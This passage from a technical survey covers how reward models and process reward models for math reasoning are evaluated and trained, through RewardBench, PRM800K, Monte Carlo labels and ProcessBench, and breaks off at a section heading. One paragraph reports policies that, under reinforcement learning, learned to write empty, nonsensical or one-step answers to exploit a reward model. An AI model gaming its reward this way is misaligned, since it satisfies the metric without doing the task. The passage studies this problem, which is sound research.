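| Human | One by GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.03 |
| Human | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4, as in RewardBench | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
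| GPT-4o rewrite | Nine by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |
| Three by randomly chosen models | Three by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

The RewardBench design predicts almost nothing. Rewriting only the human solution or changing only the wrong one barely helps, but doing both raises r² to 0.82. The original design does poorly partly because the human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a preference for shorter or longer solutions can decide many of the pairs. Increasing the number of wrong solutions from one to nine adds much less than matching the two sides did.

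In the last row, where the correct solutions also come from random models, r² stays at 0.94, so the weakness in RewardMATH's design, that reward models may recognize the style of the rewrite, probably doesn't distort the ranking much. With 14 reward models, though, small differences in r² mean little. The tests and γ also use the same problems, which must make prediction easier than it would be on new ones.

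Kim and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment for code. They collected three correct and three incorrect programs from various models for each HumanEvalPack problem. Reward models' scores on this set predicted their best-of-16 results on MBPP-Plus better than their scores on RewardBench or RM-Bench did. The experiment tested only nine reward models, but it suggests that the advice about test design isn't limited to mathematics.

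With a fixed labeling budget, collecting more answers to the same prompts also helps. According to the conference slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), an earlier study with a similar title but different authors, extra answers improved prediction more than extra prompts did.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to predict

Best-of-N uses a reward model once, on answers from a fixed language model, while reinforcement learning uses it thousands of times as the language model changes in response. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, keeps each update small.

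Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT in this way with 17 reward models, six of which are shown in the table. Before this training, the SFT model averaged 54.1% on nine tasks. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 (%) | Best-of-16 (%) | After PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
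| Tulu | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, poorly trained | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu, very poorly trained | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 can identify very bad reward models, which seriously damage the language models they are used to train. But above a score of about 50%, higher scores brought no visible benefit. The nine decent Tulu-based reward models trained on Tulu preference data, with or without the Skywork data, scored between 49.8% and 68.7% on the benchmark, and the language models they produced all scored between 59.5% and 60.7%.

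The reward model in the last row, built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, has the highest benchmark score and best-of-16 result of the 17, yet PPO with it hardly improved the language model. Two other Llama-based reward models did only slightly better. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. They use "lineage" narrowly, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also hurt, though less.

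The best-of-16 candidates came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from. The Llama-based reward models could therefore rank Tulu's ordinary answers very well, and the problem appeared only when PPO trained on their scores. Perhaps PPO moved the language model toward answers that these reward models judged inaccurately, or the sizes of their scores made poor rewards even though the order was right. Malik's team didn't separate these possibilities, but they repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained.

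Other studies found closer links between test scores and training results. For PPE, Frick's team took nine reward models from several families and used each to choose the training pairs for a separate copy of the same chatbot, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena then rated the copies by casting 12,190 votes. The best PPE measure, agreement with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.77 with these ratings. Among the tests of correctness, MATH predicted the ratings best. From the printed scores, the correlation works out at 0.75 for MATH and 0.41 for MBPP-Plus, though with only nine reward models the MBPP-Plus figure could easily be chance.

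Lineage apparently mattered less in this experiment. The 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model produced the third-best version of the chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although the two models come from unrelated families. The reward model scored the starting chatbot's answers once, before training began. It never scored answers from a chatbot already trained on its scores, so a mismatch in lineage had less opportunity to do harm. The voters were also rating general chat, where a reward model's ability to find bugs would matter little.

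Kim's 2025 study used PPO, and its best test design still predicted accuracy in mathematics with an r² above 0.83. This may differ from Malik's flat results because Kim's reward models varied far more in quality, and a few very poor models can produce a high correlation even if the good ones are indistinguishable. Most of Kim's reward models also came from different families than the language models they trained. Nearly all of them would have shared any handicap from this mismatch, so it would not have changed their ranking much.

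The choice of reward models also explains the conflicting findings about the original RewardBench. Across Malik's 17 reward models, including some that the team had deliberately made worse, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores. Among the leading public reward models that Frick's team used, higher RewardBench scores went with worse chatbots. Malik and colleagues, whose 17 models had not been tuned to the original RewardBench, suspect that some developers had tuned theirs to it.

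Kim's team found that the test most closely related to overoptimization was not the best predictor of PPO results. Tests in which the correct answer must beat every wrong one predicted best-of-N results well, since best-of-N uses only the top answer. Averaging over all the pairs worked better for PPO. PPO learns from the scores of ordinary answers as well as the best ones, so a reward model that makes many small ranking mistakes can push training in the wrong direction even if the answer it ranks first is usually right.

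Shum and colleagues saw the same difference in repository work. Two early versions of their reward model improved best-of-N by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when they used the two for reinforcement learning, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. The better reward model scored successful attempts above failed ones 9.5 points more often, and it was three times as well calibrated, meaning its scores were much closer to the actual chance of success. The worse one often gave failed attempts high scores and successful attempts low ones. Best-of-N had mostly hidden these errors because it uses only the highest-scoring attempt.

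## PRM800K: what human step labels record and what they teach

Pair tests and best-of-N results don't show whether a reward model has located the mistake in a wrong solution. Checking this requires knowing where the mistake is. In PRM800K, the source of RewardBench's wrong mathematics solutions, people marked the first bad step in tens of thousands of model-written solutions. Many developers have trained process reward models (PRMs) on these labels.

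### How the team collected the labels

Lightman and colleagues began with the base version of GPT-4, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical material. They had it solve problems from the MATH training set, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained it on those so that it would write each step on a new line. This last stage was not meant to improve its mathematical ability. A step in PRM800K is therefore a line of text, usually a sentence or an equation.

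Human labelers read the solutions step by step. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because the team didn't want to push them toward one method. They gave each step one of three labels:

| Label | When the labeler should use it |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, but makes no progress |
| Positive | The step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward |
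| Negative | Anything else |

A negative label covers steps that are mathematically wrong and also correct steps that skip too much work, since the instructions allowed only about 30 seconds to check a step. The neutral label is a little vague. The paper's main text describes it as covering ambiguous steps, such as a valid but poor suggestion. When Lightman's team turned the labels into scores, they counted neutral steps as correct, though counting them as incorrect changed the best-of-N result by less than one point.

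In phase 1 of the collection, labelers rated several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were bad. The process was slow and repetitive, and produced only about 5% of the labels. In phase 2, the solver wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeler stopped at the first negative step.

Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first mistake. One was to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple. If a solution is correct, a right-or-wrong verdict already implies that every step is correct, so step labels add nothing. If it is wrong, they add the location of the first mistake. Labeling the later steps as well would have given step labels a further advantage. The other reason was that marking the first mistake takes little extra work, because someone who judges a solution without an answer key has to look for it anyway.

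Phase 2 ran in ten rounds. In each round, the solver wrote many solutions to each problem, the best PRM so far scored them, and the labelers received the highest-scoring solutions with wrong final answers, which the team called "convincing". The team then retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round. They expected these solutions to be more useful for training than ones with obvious mistakes, because a wrong solution with a high score must contain a step that the PRM scored incorrectly. In a simulation with smaller models, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label from a random solution.

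The full release has 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Without the quality-control questions and the steps that labelers couldn't finish, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remain, covering 12,000 problems.

### One labeled solution

One record asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The solver wrote 16 steps. The first two restate the task and propose factoring both numbers into primes, and the labeler marked both as neutral. The third step is

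$$200{,}000 = 2^5\cdot 10^4 = 2^9\cdot 5^4.$$

The labeler marked it as negative, because $2^5\cdot 10^4$ is 320,000. The correct factorization is $2^6\cdot 5^5$.

The labels end there, but the solution has 13 more steps. The next 11 are correct. They show that 20! contains 18 factors of 2 and 4 factors of 5, and state that the greatest common factor takes the lower power of each shared prime. The last two steps apply this rule to the wrong factorization and get $2^9\cdot 5^4 = 320{,}000$ instead of 40,000. Whether those two steps count as wrong depends on the definition, because their result is false but follows correctly from the earlier steps.

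The labeler also rated four alternative versions of the third step. One made the same mistake and got a negative label, while the other three only suggested how to proceed and got neutral labels. The labeler spent about four and a half minutes on the whole record.

The PRM of that round had scored this solution at only about 0.01, so it had not rated the wrong solution as correct. The selection picked the most convincing wrong solutions available, but for some problems even those were probably not very convincing.

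### The best-of-N comparison in 2023

The PRM that Lightman and colleagues trained on these labels reached 78.2% in their best-of-N test. Their outcome reward model reached 72.4% and majority voting reached 69.6% when choosing from the same solutions.

The comparison is confounded because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model had about ten times as many, drawn at random, while the PRM had the selected ones. The team therefore ran a second experiment with small reward models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. All the small models were trained on the same solutions. Some were given a label for each step, some the large PRM's label for the whole solution, and some only a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large PRM's whole-solution labels came second, probably because it labeled as wrong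 some solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. With 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the outcome model did worse than majority voting, with 68.9% against 80.0%.

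An earlier study of grade-school problems found little difference between the two kinds of training. Lightman and colleagues suggested that the study used too few step labels for an advantage to appear.

The 2023 experiment's scores are now out of date. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters gets 87.1% on MATH by majority vote among only eight solutions. The 2023 experiment also measured only right answers, so it did not show how often the PRM could find the first mistake in a solution.

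### Limits as a record of natural errors

The errors in PRM800K are natural, but they all come from one fine-tuned version of GPT-4 working on one collection of competition problems. A model from 2026 that reasons at length and revises its own work may make quite different mistakes.

The way the team selected solutions also skewed the dataset. Only about 14% of the solutions end correctly, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often GPT-4 made mistakes. Errors that one series of PRMs tended to miss are overrepresented. Because the team looked for wrong final answers in phase 2, the dataset contains few solutions that reach the right answer through a bad step.

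Some of the labels may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues cited a finding that about 20% of the annotations are incorrect. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) infer that up to 25% may be wrong, because each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions before phase 2. This requirement is weaker evidence of the error rate, since many labelers may have scored above the minimum. The team also kept testing labelers and removed those whose work got worse.

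PRM800K also includes problems from the MATH test set, because Lightman's team moved 4,500 of them into training and kept only 500 for testing. Anyone who trains on the dataset and then tests on MATH problems has to remove the overlap first, as Pisano and Navigli did.

### Why continuations misjudge steps

Human labels are expensive, so many developers replaced them with Monte Carlo estimates. The developer cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many continuations reach the right answer. This requires only the correct final answer to each problem. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, used eight continuations per step. They labeled a step correct if at least one continuation succeeded, and discarded all steps after the first one labeled incorrect.

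But a step's chance of leading to the right answer can differ from its correctness. In the example with 200,000, a continuation might recompute the factorization and arrive at 40,000. One such recovery in eight is enough to label the faulty step correct. On a hard problem, a correct step may be labeled incorrect because the model can't solve the rest and all eight continuations fail.

Let *u* be the chance that one continuation succeeds after a correct step, and *v* the chance that one succeeds after a wrong step. If the continuations are independent,

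$$P(\text{correct step labeled wrong}) = (1-u)^8,$$
$$P(\text{wrong step labeled correct}) = 1-(1-v)^8.$$

The first kind of mistake happens 0.4% of the time on an easy problem with *u* = 0.5 and 66% of the time on a hard problem with *u* = 0.05. The second kind happens 57% of the time if a model recovers from a wrong step in one continuation out of ten.

Requiring more successful continuations would reduce the second kind of mistake but increase the first. Zhang's team tried a range of stricter thresholds, and the resulting PRMs got worse as the threshold rose.

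### Human, Monte Carlo and judge labels compared

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from different sources. The judge labels came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model that checked each solution step by step. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which scores a model by the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step and the share of sound solutions it accepts. The table's columns run from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH).

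| Source of the step labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (public Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Zhang's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge (Zhang's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

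Monte Carlo labels work well on grade-school problems, where a good step nearly always leads to a right answer, but very badly on Olympiad problems. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd accepted almost everything, including 95% of the sound solutions, and located only 4% of the errors. The PRM trained on Zhang's Monte Carlo labels located 12% of the errors but rejected nearly half of the sound solutions. A PRM could learn to reject sound solutions from good steps that were labeled bad because the rest of the problem was too hard.

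The comparison between Monte Carlo and judge labels is fair because both used the same 860,000 samples. The result for human labels is harder to interpret because PRM800K contains different solutions, which were chosen to be convincing. Some of its advantage may come from that choice rather than the human labels. Still, training on MATH problems alone gave the best results on the harder Olympiad sets, so what the PRM learned was not specific to MATH.

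Even this PRM located only 30% of the errors on Omni-MATH. But the PRMs in the table start from the same kind of language model, and their average scores range from 28.9 to 56.5. A good part of the weakness in early PRMs therefore came from training on labels that did not show where the errors were, which matters for the claim that reward models can't detect natural errors.

### Why best-of-N favored the weaker labels

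In best-of-8 tests, the order was almost reversed. The PRM trained on Zhang's Monte Carlo labels averaged 65.9% over seven sets of problems, the one trained on judge labels 65.3% and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. All three did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The differences are small, but it is odd that the PRM best at locating errors did not select better solutions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. They checked by hand a sample of right-answer solutions from a Qwen model and found such a step in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems. A PRM should reject these solutions, but best-of-N evaluation penalizes it for doing so if the solution it picks instead has a wrong answer.

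ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd found the error in 1.2% of them and the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. Several public PRMs gave the last step their lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these PRMs were working largely as outcome reward models.

The best way to combine step scores also depends on the labels. Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked best for PRMs trained on human or judge labels, while using only the last score worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. With Monte Carlo labels, the last score already estimates the chance of a correct answer, and multiplying the estimates counts the same information repeatedly.

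### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang's team combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on those samples did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels.

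The filter also affected how much it mattered whether the training labels were hard (correct or incorrect) or soft (the share of continuations that succeeded). The choice made little difference on the unfiltered set of 3 million samples, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering halved the set. A soft label gives a correct step a low value if the rest of the problem is difficult, which blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps that the PRM is supposed to learn.

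The final PRMs, trained on filtered hard labels, improved on the human-label result by a wide margin:

| Model | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7 billion parameters) | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a critic | 87.9 | not tested |

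The 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 12 points higher than the much larger judge that helped label its data. The filter presumably removed many of the judge's mistakes, because a wrong verdict is unlikely to match the Monte Carlo estimate by chance. It probably also removed many examples of subtle errors, because the two methods often disagree on them. On the 259 Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps, the small PRM found 56% of the errors, twice as many as the PRM trained on human labels.

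These PRMs still had trouble with solutions from stronger models. When the 7-billion-parameter PRM chose among eight solutions from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, it averaged 69.9%, slightly below the 70.2% from majority voting.

By early 2025, developers could train a good PRM without human step labels, but they still needed the final answers, a capable judge and millions of continuations. Research in 2026 has tried to remove some of these requirements.

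### Cheaper and more exact labels

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most of the continuations. They measure how a step changes the probability that a language model gives to the right answer *A*, and compare this with the change for *M* plausible wrong answers $\tilde A_m$:

$$r = \log\frac{p(A\mid q,s)}{p(A\mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}.$$

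Here *q* is the problem and *s* is the step. Suppose the faulty factorization of 200,000 lowers the probability of the correct answer, 40,000, from 0.20 to 0.10 and raises the probability of a wrong answer, 320,000, from 0.05 to 0.20. If 320,000 is the only wrong answer, the reward is log 0.5 − log 4, or about −2.1.

The comparison with wrong answers is essential. When Lee and colleagues used the right answer alone, the resulting PRM scored a random correct step above a random wrong one only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With both terms, the figure was 76.5%.

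Labeling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than with Monte Carlo estimates. The ProcessBench average rose from 27.7 to 34.6 for PRMs with 4 billion parameters, although on MATH problems the two methods were almost equal, at 39.6 and 38.8. Both averages are low, even though the team chose the decision thresholds that gave the best score on each test set. The method still needs known answers and is unreliable for early steps, when the model can't yet predict the answer well. It also shares the basic flaw of Monte Carlo labels. It rewards progress toward the answer, so a correct but routine step gets almost no reward because it changes the probabilities very little.

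Pisano and Navigli get exact labels by using planning problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, instead of mathematics, so that a program can check every move. A move that breaks the rules, such as putting a large disc on a smaller one, scores 0. A move that makes the goal unreachable scores 0.25, one that forces the solver to return to an earlier position scores 0.5, a legal detour scores 0.75, and a move on a shortest path scores 1. They produced almost a million scored steps from 14,714 problems without human labelers or continuations.

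They added these steps to existing training data and tested the PRMs on ProcessBench:

| Training data | Average without planning steps | Average with planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Zhang's filtered data (already trained PRM) | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The planning steps helped most where the original labels were worst. They also made the PRMs more likely to mark steps as wrong. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd located 13.6% of the errors, up from 4.0%, but accepted only 79.7% of the sound solutions, down from 96.7%. The Omni-MATH score of the PRM trained on PRM800K fell from 53.2 to 51.6. The benefit was larger outside mathematics. On questions in biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic, the same PRM's average rose from 27.6 to 33.5.

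The planning steps come from templates and don't read like ordinary reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli recommend them only as an addition to other data. These steps do help with mathematics, which is a little surprising. Pisano and Navigli suggest that checking whether a move is allowed teaches a PRM to check whether a step's assumptions hold, and in a sample of 100 cases they saw more objections to badly set-up problems.

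Pisano and Navigli's PRM800K result of 60.6 is also higher than Zhang's 56.5 for the same data and language model. Zhang's team had merged neutral labels with positive ones, while Pisano and Navigli kept all three levels and trained the PRM to predict a number. The neutral labels may therefore contain useful information. But this PRM, too, is quicker to reject steps. On Omni-MATH it located 49.7% of the errors, compared with 29.8% for Zhang's, and accepted 57.3% of the sound solutions, compared with 86.1%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms might prefer Zhang's version despite its lower score.

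### Training without any labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor final answers. They took the solutions from PRM800K, removed the labels, and had a language model with 14 billion parameters estimate how plausible each possible location of the first error was. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the model gives to a plus or a minus sign after step *t*, the score for a first error at step *j* is

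$$S(j)=\log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+.$$

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus sign at each step in turn. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is then 0.10, at step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The remaining 0.22 is the probability of no error.

Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together so the model could use its markings of earlier solutions as examples for later ones. They trained a PRM to find error locations with high joint scores. Without a correction, the joint score could favor useless patterns, such as placing every error at the first step.

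The trained PRM did better on ProcessBench than the same language model judging solutions one at a time, scoring 39.8 against 26.6 on the Omni-MATH set. The PRM's average over the four ProcessBench sets is 48.4, below the 56.5 that Zhang's team got with human labels and a smaller model. On PRM800K itself, the PRM picked the same first error as the human labelers in only a third of the flawed solutions.

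This hardly mattered for best-of-8, where the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1% and an otherwise identical PRM trained on the human labels averaged 60.0%. In reinforcement learning, the unsupervised PRM was more stable. When Gadetsky's team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the human-label PRM's scores alone, training collapsed within 50 iterations, but with the unsupervised PRM it ran to the end. With a general Qwen model, both PRMs eventually failed. With the human-label PRM, the model learned to write empty or nonsensical answers, and with the unsupervised PRM it learned to write one sensible step and stop.

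The method still depends partly on human judgment, because Lightman's team selected the PRM800K solutions using PRMs trained on human labels and checks of the final answers. A random set of solutions would have more obvious errors and might not work as well.

### Errors that the solver later repairs

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, keep some of the human labels but object to treating everything after the first error as lost. Current reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. Under Lightman's scoring rule, one bad step permanently lowers the product of the step scores, even if the solver fixes it later.

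Gan and colleagues instead track the probability $g_t$ that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step *t*. For each step, their PRM predicts a "break" probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a "repair" probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes an earlier error:

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

If the reasoning is valid and the next step has a break probability of 0.9, $g$ drops to 0.1. If the step after that has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, $g$ rises to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.815.

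Because the final value depends on every step, a right-or-wrong label for the whole solution also helps train the predictions for earlier steps. Gan's team used only 20% of PRM800K, with three solutions labeled by outcome for each one with step labels. They report average improvements over Zhang's PRM of 5.6% in beam search, which repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions, and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These are gains in reaching right answers, and a PRM can produce them without getting better at locating errors.

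The repair predictions must come almost entirely from the outcome labels, because the human labels stop at the first error and so contain almost no examples of a solver correcting itself. To teach a PRM directly what a successful repair looks like, people would also have to label the steps after the mistake.

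## Finding the first wrong step, from school problems to research proofs

ProcessBench, like PRM800K, records only the first mistake in a solution. Zheng and colleagues chose this because experts could disagree about whether later steps that follow correctly from a mistake are wrong. A model tested on ProcessBench therefore has to identify the earliest wrong step or reply that there is none.

### How ProcessBench works

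The errors are all natural, since they come from 3,400 solutions written by twelve open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Of these solutions, 400 are for grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 1,000 are for competition problems from MATH, and 2,000 are for mostly Olympiad-level problems, split evenly between OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Zheng's team balanced the solutions between right and wrong final answers. Models divide their work into lines very differently, so the team had a language model split every solution again into logically complete steps. At least three experts then labeled each solution. They counted a step as wrong if it had a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification.

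One problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model subtracts 360 and correctly gets cos 208°. In its third step it states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and it ends with the answer 28. The correct identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), and the correct answer is 152. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the mistake by trying θ = 30°, since cos 30° is positive and cos 150° is negative.

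The score is the harmonic mean of *a*, the share of flawed solutions in which the checker locates the first error, and *b*, the share of sound solutions that it accepts:

$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

On GSM8K, the process reward model (PRM) Skywork-PRM-7B located 61.8% of the first errors and accepted 82.9% of the error-free solutions. Its score is the harmonic mean of these rates, 2 × 61.8 × 82.9 / (61.8 + 82.9) = 70.8. On Omni-MATH the rates were 14.0% and 41.9%, for a score of 21.0. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower rate, so a checker that approves everything scores poorly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accepted every error-free GSM8K solution but located 7.7% of the errors, so it scored 14.3 even though it was right in 52% of all cases.

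Guessing scores much lower here than on pairs. If solutions have nine steps, roughly the average on the Olympiad sets, and the first error is equally likely at any step, the best blind strategy is to answer "no error" a quarter of the time and otherwise pick a step at random. This strategy accepts 25% of the sound solutions and locates 8.3% of the errors, for a score of 12.5. Skywork's score of 21.0 on Omni-MATH is not much better.

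### Scores from grade school to Olympiad level

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained a reward model called TCRM without step labels, using only whether final answers were right. He trained its score after each token to predict its final score, so a sudden drop points to a mistake. When a model trained this way was given the Fibonacci numbers as 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, its score fell sharply at the 10, which should have been 8.

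Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a PRM that writes an analysis of each step, with access to the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. In their tests, a version without access to the later steps put the first error in the wrong place 37.6% of the time. Adding those steps cut this to 15.7%, largely because the PRM stopped marking detours as errors when the solver later made good use of them.

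| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| TCRM (8 billion parameters) | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K (7 billion) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPRM (14 billion) | 74.7 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
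| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first three checkers score similarly on school problems but very differently on Olympiad problems. From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, the score drops by 50 points for Skywork's PRM, 24 for the PRM trained on human labels and 11 for o1-mini. GPRM's score doesn't drop, partly because its GSM8K score is unimpressive.

Specialized PRMs have improved less since early 2025 than one might expect. GPRM averages 75.8, below the 78.3 of the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and far below the 87.9 of o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. Gan and colleagues built a PRM that tracks whether a solver has repaired its errors. It did better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on MATH but worse overall. They concluded that step labels remain particularly important for locating errors.

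### Why the scores fall

Longer solutions give a checker more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of good steps, and does so independently each time, it accepts a sound solution of *n* steps with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = (1-f)^n.$$

With *f* = 2%, a correct solution passes 90% of the time if it has five steps, 67% if it has 20, and 36% if it has 50, even though the checker is equally good at judging a single step in all three cases.

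ProcessBench solutions are too short for length to explain much of the drop in acceptance rates. Skywork accepted 82.9% of sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, implying false alarms on about 3.6% of good steps. At the same rate, it would accept about 73% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps, but it accepted only 31.9%. Length therefore accounts for about 10 of the 51 percentage points it lost. The rest implies that its false-alarm rate rose to about 12% per step.

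A badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the rest either. Skywork's PRM gives each step a number, and Zheng's team counted a step as wrong if its number fell below the threshold that worked best on GSM8K. When they chose the best threshold for each set separately, the OlympiadBench score rose only from 22.9 to 27.1 and the Omni-MATH score from 21.0 to 23.1.

Training a process reward model (PRM) to catch more errors can also make it reject more correct solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports training a PRM in stages to approve fewer wrong steps. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors it located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter and easier, acceptance fell only from 96.4% to 93.8%.

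Right answers reached through wrong steps also become more common as problems get harder. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of solutions with right final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that has learned to predict final answers will tend to approve these solutions. But they make up only about a third of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 259 of 759. Skywork's PRM located the error in at most 21% of the other 500, even if every error it located was in that group.

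Experts also disagreed more on the harder sets. The first three annotators agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions that the team kept, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are probably still wrong. But o1-mini, which never saw the experts' labels, matched them on 74.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 91.7% of the sound ones. So disputed labels may well lower a strong checker's score somewhat, but they can't explain a score of 21.

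Unfamiliar problems and solution styles lower PRMs' scores, but they don't explain the fall on harder problems. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, blame unfamiliarity because PRMs train on a narrow range of problems and on solutions by only a few models. Showing a PRM similar questions and steps as examples raised its average score from 59.9 to 65.8. But the examples added more on GSM8K (9.0 points) than on Omni-MATH (6.4). Zhu's team also found that Olympiad problems resemble MATH problems more closely than GSM8K problems do. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, a PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains only MATH problems, should do worst on GSM8K, but it does best there.

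That leaves the mathematics itself and the early PRMs' training labels, which were least reliable on hard problems. A strong solver such as o1-mini can work through a doubtful step before judging it.

### Proofs by frontier models

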